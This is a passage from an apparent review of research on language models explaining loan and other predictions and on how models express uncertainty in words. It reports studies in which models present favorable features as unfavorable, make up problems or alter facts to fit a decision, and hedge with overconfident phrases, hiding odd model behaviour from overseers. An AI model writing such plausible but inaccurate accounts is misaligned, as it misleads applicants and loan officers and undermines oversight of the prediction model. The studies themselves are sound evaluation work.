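People also make mistakes at this task. Members of Ichmoukhamedov's team wrote 60 narratives and got about 97% of the signs and 93 to 95% of the values right. The four language models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did about as well on signs and slightly better on values. Their sign accuracy was 96 to 99% with a detailed prompt that included instructions to convey rank and sign, but only 77 to 92% with a brief prompt containing the same data.

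### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They used data on German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese secondary-school students and US law students. For each dataset, they trained a model to predict a bad outcome and based a decision on the prediction. For example, people with a high predicted credit risk were refused a loan, and employees predicted to quit were hypothetically denied a promotion. They then picked 100 people per dataset who had received the unfavorable decision and had five language models explain it to each of them.

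Another language model extracted the values, signs and ranks from the narratives. The researchers checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct. These were the results over all four datasets:

| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
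| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The first two models cost the most to use and the last two the least. All five copied most values correctly, but the accuracy gap between the cheapest models and the others was largest for signs. With three features per narrative, a sign accuracy of 71% means almost one wrong direction per narrative on average.

In 86% of these sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values a *plausible falsehood*. In the German data, for instance, having no checking account and having a credit history in the category labelled "critical" both lowered the predicted risk. Both sound bad, and GPT-4o mini never described either correctly. The two small models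 presented more than half of all favorable features as unfavorable, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so with 3%.

The clearest case concerned work experience. Among the Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always lowered the predicted risk of quitting. GPT-4o mini reversed this effect in 37 of 39 narratives, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment. Many people would find that explanation convincing, even though it contradicts the prediction model's calculation.

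The error affected women more than men because 53% of women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature to 37% of women and 70% of men. The gap by age was similar, with 34% for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% for older ones. When the researchers changed only the stated age of the younger employees, accuracy fell only from 34% to 32%. The language model was therefore making the same mistake about everyone with little experience, most of whom were young, rather than treating people differently because of their age.

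An earlier experiment supports the idea that common expectations override the data. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the signs in SHAP tables before giving them to language models, so that scoring goals, for example, appeared to hurt a football team's chances of winning an award. The language models changed 15 to 31% of the signs back to the original direction, whereas they got less than 4% of signs wrong on unaltered tables. If a prediction model has learned something odd from bad data, an overseer most needs to see the odd attribution, and a language model that changes its sign to something more plausible hides it.

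Other errors arose when the top features gave no grounds for the decision. For a third of the Portuguese students, all three top features pointed towards passing, yet the model had still assigned them to remedial classes. This can happen when many small features count against someone, or when the threshold is low (here, a 10% risk of failing was enough). Asked to explain the decision from those three features, Ministral 14B and Mistral Large made up problems, writing that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts instead, writing that employees with outside job offers had received few. A truthful narrative would have stated that the three largest features favored the student and that many smaller ones led to the decision. Showing only three features made this harder to write.

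### Hiding protected attributes

The prediction models in this study did not use the *protected attributes* sex, age, race and health, and the prompts included this fact. Van den Bulck and colleagues generated each narrative with the person's real attributes, without them, and with one of them swapped, for example by describing a girl as a boy. If a swap alone changes the text, the label caused the change.

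The labels had little effect on accuracy but did affect what the narratives covered. In 38% of its narratives for non-white law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. Describing the non-white applicants as white reduced their share to 10%. These disclaimers use up words. The law school narratives with one mentioned 10.7% of the less important features, compared with 23.6% for those without one. GPT-4o mini mentioned health for 28% of students in poor health, and in nearly half of these cases it falsely claimed that health had affected the outcome.

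To measure tone, the researchers counted positive and negative words from a standard list and computed

$$\text{tone} = \frac{\text{positive words} - \text{negative words}}{\text{positive words} + \text{negative words}},$$

which ranges from −1 to 1. The averages for the five language models lay between 0.29 and 0.41, so the narratives were upbeat overall even though every one of them explained a decision against the reader. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys (0.37) than to girls (0.44), and describing the girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36. Such a difference is small. In a text with 20 words from the list, it would mean replacing less than one positive word with a negative one. The list was also designed for product reviews, so a word like "risk" counts as negative even when it only names what the model predicts. Nobody has tested whether applicants would notice the difference.

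Choosing a stronger language model and hiding protected attributes helped with different problems. All 19 significant gaps in accuracy between groups or versions occurred in the three cheaper models, because the other two made too few errors for gaps to show. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for half of the 34 gaps in coverage, and GPT-4.1 produced some of the six in tone. Hiding the attributes removed most of the gaps in coverage and tone, but it didn't stop plausible falsehoods about work experience, and it lowered GPT-4o mini's value accuracy for women from 96% to 84%. Only the two most expensive models with the attributes hidden showed no significant differences between groups. The study used a single prompt design and could have missed small differences because it had only 100 people per dataset.

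### Checking and revising automatically

A bank could have a person compare every narrative with its SHAP table, but He and Martens automated the comparison and used the result to correct the text. Their system works in a loop:

1. A language model reads the narrative and extracts the rank, sign and value of each feature.
2. Ordinary software compares these with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches.
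3. A language model rewrites the narrative using the list.
4. The process repeats until the software finds no more errors or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

For the invented refusal letter, the list would include errors in the rank and value of the loan length, the rank of the account balance, and the sign of the credit history. Some versions of the system also include corrections in the feedback, for instance that the credit history lowered the risk.

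He and Martens tested the loop on 100 narratives with four features each, covering five datasets. DeepSeek-V3 had written them, and the researchers deliberately took the worst of its four attempts. About 30 contained at least one error. After two rounds of revision by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number fell to 3. GPT-5 also did well when the feedback only located the errors, but the other three models did better when it included the corrections:

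| Language model | Errors remain after feedback that only locates them | Errors remain after feedback with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 narratives | 8 narratives |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14 | 7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 |

Some of these remaining errors were false alarms caused by ambiguous wording. If a narrative calls one feature's effect "slight" and another's "minor", even a careful reader can't tell which mattered more, and the extraction step may report a wrong rank. When the feedback was vague, Claude often solved this by stating the rank, as in "the second most impactful factor". The explicit corrections told it to move sentences and change nothing else, so the ambiguous wording stayed. Having five language models extract the information and vote helped in most tests, but it tended to make DeepSeek's results worse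 because the other four models extracted less reliably.

Most models improved little after the second round. Longer explanations were harder to repair. GPT-5's final rank accuracy dropped from 97% with four features to 83% with eight. A bank that adds features to give a fuller explanation should therefore expect more mistakes about their order.

The researchers also added a language model to edit the text for coherence, and this nearly cancelled the benefit. With Claude, 28 of the 100 narratives still contained errors after two rounds. The editor suggested grouping the favorable features together, which disrupted the ranking, and sometimes suggested reversing a feature's effect to match common sense. An overseer should often see sentences such as "surprisingly, this counted in the applicant's favor", even though they may read awkwardly.

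The loop doesn't check the reasons in a narrative. The extraction step records them, but the software has nothing to compare them with. A narrative could therefore be rated "100% faithful" even if it included the claim that people who have borrowed before are under financial strain.

### Why a faithful text can still mislead

Van den Bulck and colleagues print one refusal letter in full, about a 48-month loan. The letter has perfect scores for value, sign and rank, but it also tells the applicant that the most effective way to get approved would be to ask for a much shorter loan, ideally about 18 months. Nobody had run the credit model on an 18-month loan. The language model had instructions to give advice but no calculation to base it on, and it probably took the 18 months from the average loan length among approved applicants.

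The loan officer in the invented case might go through the same reasoning with numbers. If the application was refused because the loan was long, and the length added 0.18, then a shorter loan should bring the estimate down to

$$0.58 - 0.18 = 0.40,$$

which is below the limit of 0.50. But a SHAP value compares the applicant's loan with the whole range of loans in the data, not with a particular shorter one. Suppose the bank offers loans of 12, 36 and 60 months, all equally common, and that length affects the estimate independently of the other features. Here are two models that the bank might have, with their estimates for this applicant at each length:

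| Loan length | Estimate from model A | Estimate from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 36 months | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| 60 months (requested) | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| **Average over lengths** | **0.40** | **0.40** |

Loan length has a SHAP value of 0.58 − 0.40 = +0.18 in both models, so the SHAP table and any narrative written from it would be the same. Yet the bank would approve a 36-month loan with model A and refuse it with model B. The 0.40 is an average, and neither model gives that estimate for any loan the applicant could choose.

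Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every attribution method whose contributions, like SHAP's, add up to the prediction and combine in a simple way when models are added together. For moderately complex models, such a method can do no better than random guessing at questions such as which change to the input would alter the outcome. SHAP values may still answer such questions correctly, but there is no guarantee that they will. The paper recommends the more direct approach of changing the input and running the model again.

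Specialists make the same mistake as the officer. Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have claimed that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. Other papers have treated a feature's importance to the model as its importance to the outcome being predicted. Sarpong and Commey say that supporting such claims requires a separate causal model of how the features and the outcome affect each other.

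Most of the evidence on lay people comes from charts. Participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanation formats, found bar charts of attributions easy to understand, but some assumed that the bars showed causes. One who wanted to improve their health planned to "target the biggest factors". Xuan and colleagues checked for this mistake in their test of over-interpretation. After showing people how important each feature was to a diabetes model, they asked whether raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The correct answer was that the chart didn't show whether it would.

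However, researchers disagree about what a good reader should conclude. When Martens and colleagues tested XAIstories, they asked almost the same question, which was how the model's decision would probably change if two features rose or fell. They accepted one answer as correct, based on how the model actually behaved. Readers who used the SHAP values to predict such changes could therefore score well on this test and badly on Xuan and colleagues' test. If narratives lead to higher scores on such a question, readers may have understood the model better, or they may have been more willing to draw a conclusion that happened to be right.

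Running the model again shows the officer what it would output for a shorter loan, but not whether a shorter loan would make this person more likely to repay. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people distinguish between changing a prediction and changing the outcome. Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some learned only that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000. Others also read an explanation for each of nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Participants then rated whether Tom should act on each factor to try to earn more.

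In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who read the explanations were more willing to recommend such steps than those who saw only the prediction, but they didn't think the factors predicted salary any better. The explanations had changed their beliefs about what causes a higher salary. The effect was small overall, and absent for education and for working in the public or private sector, which people already thought worth acting on. A second experiment, with 271 people, found the same effect.

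The second experiment also tested a remedy. In a note, some participants read that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described those correlations, not the causes of a higher salary. Their willingness to recommend action fell to about the level of participants who had seen no explanation. The note appeared before the questions and again beside them as a reminder, so a single line at the end of a long report might have less effect.

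These experiments used what-if statements rather than narratives written from SHAP values, but a loan report should contain a what-if statement if the officer is going to think about shorter loans anyway. Leaving out the SHAP values, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did, stops her from subtracting 0.18, but "the main reason was the length of the loan" still suggests what to change. If the bank had model B, it could write:

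> The model estimates a 58% chance that this applicant will default. The bank refuses loans at 50% or above. Compared with the model's average prediction, the 60-month loan term raised the estimate most, followed by the €150 account balance. A record without missed payments lowered it. We also ran the model for a 36-month loan with everything else unchanged, and the estimate was 52%, still above the limit. The model learned from patterns in past loans, so the lower estimate does not show that a shorter loan would make the applicant more likely to repay.

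## How language models use words for uncertainty

A language model that writes up the loan case may write "the applicant is likely to default" and then add "I am fairly sure of this". The first phrase should express the credit model's 0.58, while the second expresses the language model's confidence in its own statement. A loan officer who reads both in one paragraph can easily treat them as a single judgment. Most research is on the second kind of phrase, because researchers can ask a language model thousands of factual questions and check the answers.

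The probability inside a language model, the phrase it writes, and the number a reader takes from that phrase can all differ. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compare all three in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. The internal probability is easiest to find on multiple-choice questions. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, so researchers can take its probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to 1. They can also ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

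A model's words for uncertainty can mislead readers in several ways. The model may be wrong on half the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.9. Its phrase may not match its internal probability, or may be the same for every answer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Readers may also take a phrase to mean a different probability from the model's, as people do with each other's phrases.

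Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of openly available models in seven languages to see where calibration is lost. They sorted answers by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, a measure called *expected calibration error*. On multiple-choice questions, internal probabilities had an average error of 0.11. That error rose to 0.28 when the prompt also asked for a hedging phrase. Hedging phrases were less well calibrated than internal probabilities, and the percentages that models wrote about their own answers were the worst calibrated. Some of these percentages were below 25% on questions with four options, although a random guess would have a 25% chance of being correct.

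Percentages are usually better than words for a credit model's estimate, and this result doesn't contradict that. The bank can check the 58% against past defaults, but a language model that writes "I am 75% sure" usually hasn't calculated that number from anything.

### The numbers that models attach to phrases

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models for the probability, from 0 to 100, of an event described by each of 11 phrases. Each model answered ten times per phrase. The researchers compared the results with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

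The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other phrases, the models tended to give higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. People also disagree with each other about this word. Some place it near zero and others near 50.

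If a language model writes "possible" for a 51% chance and the reader takes it to mean 37%, the belief shift is −14 points. The reader is falsely reassured if the event is a default and too pessimistic if it is a recovery. Petridis and colleagues saw signs that the upward shift was larger for negative phrases such as "unlikely", but the difference averaged only 2.1 points and was of borderline statistical significance.

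The models also treat opposites more symmetrically than people do. People's average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. Replacing "likely to default" with "unlikely to repay" would raise the implied risk of default by about 4 points on the models' numbers and by 15 on people's. A language model that swaps these phrases to vary its style could change what the loan officer believes.

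Asking the models to explain their numbers made most of them more consistent across attempts, but it didn't remove the upward shift. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, once gave "impossible" a 90% chance after misreading the scale. Another small model rated "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the prompt's text would appear in ordinary writing.

### From number to word and back

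A report writer needs the opposite skill, choosing a phrase for a number. Petridis and colleagues tested the two directions together. They gave a model a number and asked for a phrase, then gave it the phrase in a separate query and asked for a number. The *round-trip error* is the distance between the two numbers. Suppose a model gets 58 and answers "likely", then reads "likely" as 70. The error is

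$$|58 - 70| = 12.$$

A useful model has to be off by less than 25 on average, because a model that ignored the input and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. Random guessing is too easy a standard, since two numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 differ by 33.3 on average.

Even a perfectly consistent model makes some error if it has few phrases. If it can return only $k$ evenly spaced numbers, each one stands for a stretch of the scale $100/k$ wide. The average distance from the middle of that stretch is a quarter of its width, or $25/k$. These are some of the results, from 150 round trips per model:

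| Model | Different numbers returned | Lowest possible error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.79 | 7.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |

Four small models did worse than always answering 50, and Mistral 7B's results were statistically indistinguishable from chance. When given the same number five times, Gemma 4 8B used about three different phrases for it, so two applicants with identical scores could get noticeably different reports.

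A low error shows only that a model is consistent with itself. A model that wrote "unlikely" for 80 and read "unlikely" back as 80 would score perfectly but mislead readers. GPT-5.5 returned about twice as many levels as ICD 203 has, but readers may not notice such fine distinctions. A loan officer, for example, may see no difference between "likely" and "quite likely".

### When "very likely" answers are mostly wrong

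Results from another research group seem to contradict this. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, report the following values for GPT-4o:

| Phrase | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

Petridis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and found a round-trip error of only 7 points. They asked what a phrase means, whereas Duan and colleagues had the model answer science questions with hedges, checked the answers, and fitted a number to each phrase to predict which answers were correct. The 0.36 means roughly that GPT-4o's "very likely" answers were right about a third of the time. Both results can hold, just as a weather forecaster can know that "very likely" means about 85% and still be wrong on most of the days when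 she uses it.

The exact values deserve little weight. Duan and colleagues fitted them on 300 questions per dataset and acknowledge that values for rare phrases are unstable. To make these more stable, they pulled the values of similarly spelled phrases closer together. "Can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all got the same value, and the 0.00 for "likely" probably comes from a handful of wrong answers.

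When Duan and colleagues scored hedged answers using the numbers people assign to the hedging phrases, the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where it used more confident phrases slightly more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

### Putting another model's probability into words

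In the loan case, the credit model supplies the number, so the language model doesn't have to judge its own knowledge. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5.4, in this situation. They simulated a prediction as 100 slightly different probabilities, like the estimates from retrained versions of the bank's model. Each language model had to pick one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

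The language models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input again, but their phrases often didn't follow the order of the numbers. For example, a model lost points if it called a higher probability "unlikely" and a lower one "likely". The models did much worse on uncertainty than on likelihood. Their choices also depended on the subject, so the same numbers could get different phrases in a cancer prediction and a restaurant recommendation.

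Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave the models the exact likelihood and a measure of certainty, in case the models had trouble working out the statistics from 100 raw values. The subject then mattered less, but the phrases still matched the numbers poorly, which suggests that the problem was the choice of words.

The uncertainty score may be too harsh. For a probability near one half, the simulated estimates had a standard deviation of about 7 points in the least certain cases and under 2 in the most certain. A sensible writer might call all of these "somewhat certain" or better, but the score also penalized models for leaving phrases unused. The likelihood task was a fairer test because it covered probabilities from 5% to 95%. A bank can avoid the problem by using ordinary software to insert the 58%, the range and any phrase from a fixed table, and having the language model write only the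 surrounding sentences.

### When the model's own knowledge changes the phrase

A language model may also have to interpret someone else's uncertainty phrase, for instance when it summarizes an analyst's report. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave 94 people and ten language models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought this was. None of them could know anything about the pets, so their answers depended only on the phrase. Seven of the models matched the most common human answers better than the average participant did.

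The researchers then used trivia statements, half true and half false. Whether a statement is true shouldn't affect the answer, because the question is still what Maria believes. But the six best models gave the same phrase a number 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller gap. In a check with 400 science statements, nine of the ten models showed a gap of 6 to 17 points.

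Language models can change how certain a finding sounds when they summarize it. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies in which scientists called their finding "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main driver of climate change. When the finding was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline no longer reports how sure the invented scientists were, though many readers will prefer its softer wording. A language model could soften a credit model's surprising prediction in the same way.

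These figures are for models from 2024. Petridis and colleagues gave newer models the phrases without any statement that could be true or false, so their results don't show whether the bias persists. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that the subject still influences newer models' wording, but they didn't vary whether a prediction agreed with what the models had learned.

### What readers think the model knows

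In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in a journal in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the US a language model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, each with an explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing the model's internal confidence. One group saw the model's usual explanations. Another saw explanations of three different lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure".

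The researchers compared calibration error, where lower is better, and *discrimination*. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and measure | Internal confidence | Readers, usual explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
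| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the usual explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well. Readers of the multiple-choice answers were also too confident. This overconfidence may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so people used to its normal performance would have expected too much.

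Length alone raised participants' confidence. They trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and trusted a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" least. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

"Matched wording" means that readers saw "I am not sure" when the model's internal confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. No participant received a full set of matched explanations. The researchers kept only the responses from the second experiment in which the wording happened to fit, and they chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on those same responses. With GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.150 at the chosen cut-offs but averaged 0.203 over all the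 cut-offs they tried, which is still an improvement on 0.264, but a smaller one.

Matched wording didn't make participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the model, and across these experiments they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. A loan officer who learns that an estimate is doubtful can do more, such as ask the applicant for documents.

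GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are now old models. Later work has mostly retested the link between internal confidence and wording. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most modern models still expressed their confidence poorly in words, though carefully designed prompts made their hedges competitive with other methods. Terranova and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and wording in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Neither study measured how much readers trusted the answers. Rathi and colleagues (2025), as cited by Terranova and colleagues, did study readers and found that people rely too much on overconfident models across languages.

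### Training a model to hedge faithfully

Training is one likely cause of the gap. Developers adjust language models using people's ratings of responses, and people tend to like detailed, confident ones. During training, software called a *reward model* predicts these ratings. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores.

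Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, try to repair this with further training. Their method creates its own examples in five steps:

1. Draw an answer from the model. The researchers drew ten for each question.
2. Split the answer into separate claims.
3. For each claim, calculate the share of the model's other answers that don't contradict it. This share is the model's confidence.
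4. Look up the phrase for that confidence in a fixed table and add it to the claim.
5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer.

The researchers then train the model on the new answers, so that it learns to hedge without repeating the whole procedure. They don't need to supply the correct answers. If seven of ten answers name Woody Allen as a film's director and the other three name three different people, each Allen answer agrees with six of the other nine, which gives a confidence of 0.67. The table assigns "likely" to confidence between 0.55 and 0.70, so the training example becomes "It is likely that Woody Allen directed the film."

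To score the result, Eikema and colleagues compare this confidence, $C$, with how certain the answer sounds, $D$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |D - C|.$$

If a model's confidence is 0.67, a flat "Woody Allen directed the film" scores $1 - |1 - 0.67| = 0.67$, because it sounds completely certain. If "likely" sounds like 0.65, adding it raises the score to 0.98. The overall score averages over ten levels of confidence, so a model can't do well just by sounding certain on easy questions. An overall score of 0.5 means the hedges have no relation to the model's confidence.

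Three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters initially scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores to between 0.55 and 0.59, while the best version of the training raised them to between 0.71 and 0.79. The training also helped on two other sets of questions, and it reduced the largest model's accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. A version that gave numbers instead of phrases scored slightly higher, at 0.81 compared with 0.78.

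A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will learn to call it "certain", because the method measures agreement rather than truth. The low-confidence phrases are also a problem. After training, one model answered a question about a film's director with "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This was its best guess, but most people would read it as a denial, because "unlikely" draws attention to reasons why he wasn't the director. "I don't know, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley" would be clearer. On the main test, the model described about a third of its answers as "impossible". The evaluation couldn't detect this problem, because GPT-5 judged how certain the answers sounded and no human readers took part.

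### One table for every reader

Ulmer and colleagues object to reducing uncertainty to a fixed list of phrases and numbers. They want models to express uncertainty more as people do and to adapt to individual users. People hedge more with listeners of higher status, for example, and two people may act differently on the same hedge because one tolerates more risk.

However, Ulmer and colleagues' own experiments show why uncontrolled adaptation is dangerous. They asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions and changed only the role the model played, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Both the amount of hedging and its calibration varied greatly between roles. In some settings, emphatic phrases went with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Ulmer and colleagues therefore also ask for consistency, meaning that a model should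 use similar expressions for similarly probable events.

Language is a stronger reason to adapt the table. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers to give numerical ranges for hedged answers in their own languages. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain answers higher numbers than English, French and German speakers did, and Japanese speakers gave the most certain answers lower numbers. The study had only seven to ten people per language, and the differences may partly reflect how GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases. Still, a bank that just translated its English table could mislead customers who speak another language.

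Eikema and colleagues' method doesn't depend on a particular table. When they replaced all the phrases with a different set, the score was 0.80, about the same as before. A developer could therefore keep the estimated confidence as a number and use a separate, tested table for each language or group of readers. For the loan report, the bank should use the same table for every applicant and still print the 58% beside the phrase.

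## Testing what readers believe after reading a model explanation

A bank that words a report carefully may still not know whether the report helps loan officers judge applicants or only makes them feel better informed. The simplest check is to ask them. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation charts for seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Participants saw each chart once on its own and once beside a text that GPT-5.6 Sol had written about it. On five-point scales, the texts raised average agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points, from 3.61, and average trust in the model's prediction by 0.26 points, from 3.76. Perceived understanding rose in every scenario, and it rose most among people who rarely used explanation tools. A smaller study with texts from GPT-4o had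 similar results.

### What ratings leave out

These gains matter if the aim is to make charts less confusing. But the researchers never asked participants questions about the charts that had right answers, so nobody knows whether participants understood the models better or only thought they did. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that logical-sounding text could produce an illusion of understanding. Nearly all the rise in trust went together with a rise in perceived understanding, as one would expect whether or not the understanding was real.

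A text that raises trust by 0.26 points helps readers if the model's prediction is right but harms them if it is wrong, and the trust rating is the same in both cases. Some texts also included reasons for trust that weren't in the chart. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to include any accuracy improvements from the source study, so it ended the text about circuit boards with the finding that such heatmaps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%.

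People can even rate a less helpful design above a more helpful one. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies by Buçinca and colleagues. In one, how much people trusted and preferred an explanation did not predict how well they performed with it. In the other, people gave the worst ratings to the design that helped them most.

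### A test with four versions of the report

A better test gives officers a task and compares their answers across versions of the report. The bank takes a set of applications and assigns each officer at random to one of four versions:

| Version | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Numbers | The estimate, limit, range and feature attributions |
| Text | The written explanation only |
| Both | The numbers and the explanation |
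| Placebo | The numbers and an explanation written for a different applicant |

Comparing "both" with "numbers" shows what the text adds, and comparing "text" with "numbers" shows what officers lose or gain when the text replaces the figures. The placebo, an explanation about the wrong applicant, separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any explanation. If officers become as confident after reading the placebo as after reading the correct explanation, the content can't be the reason.

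An officer reading a placebo explanation may notice that it mentions a 24-month loan while the table shows 60 months. It is useful to know whether officers notice, because those who miss the mismatch aren't checking the text against the numbers. To measure the effect of a placebo that nobody notices, the bank should pick texts that give no figures and mention similar features.

For each application, officers answer four questions:

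1. What probability of default does the model give? The answers show the belief shift and the spread.
2. Would you approve the loan, refuse it, or look further?
3. How confident are you in that decision?
4. If the loan were 36 months instead of 60, would the model's estimate be higher, lower or about the same, or can't you tell?

The bank can check the last answer by running the model again. "Can't tell" has to be an option because SHAP values alone often aren't enough to answer the question.

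Some of the cases must give officers a good reason to distrust the model. A 58% estimate isn't wrong just because the applicant repays, so the bank should plant errors that an attentive person could find. It could drop a zero from an applicant's income or use a model trained on too little data.

Results for cases where the model is wrong must be reported separately, because overall accuracy can hide them. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and officers follow it 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong. They decide correctly in 64 of the 80 cases where it is right and in 4 of the 20 where it is wrong, or 68 in total. If a reassuring text makes them follow the model 90% of the time, they decide correctly in 72 and 2 cases, or 74 in total. Accuracy rises by six points, but the officers catch half as many of the model's mistakes. If the model had been wrong in half of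 the test cases, the same change in behavior would have left accuracy at 50%.

Researchers call the better goal *appropriate reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. To measure it, an experimenter can ask for an answer before showing the advice and another one afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results as follows:

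| First answer | Advice | Reader keeps the answer | Reader changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

A test can measure reliance only in cases where the reader's first answer differs from the model's advice, so it needs plenty of cases on which readers and the model are likely to disagree.

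### Five tasks with language models as readers

The energy-forecast experiments by Lukassen and colleagues come closest to this design, although their readers were language models. A prediction model forecast one household's weekly electricity use from its consumption in earlier weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values for 60 weeks into short explanations, then served as the readers, making 2,730 judgments across five experiments. The table compares their accuracy when they had only the SHAP values with their accuracy when they also had the explanation.

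| Task | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with a placebo group | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast would change if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
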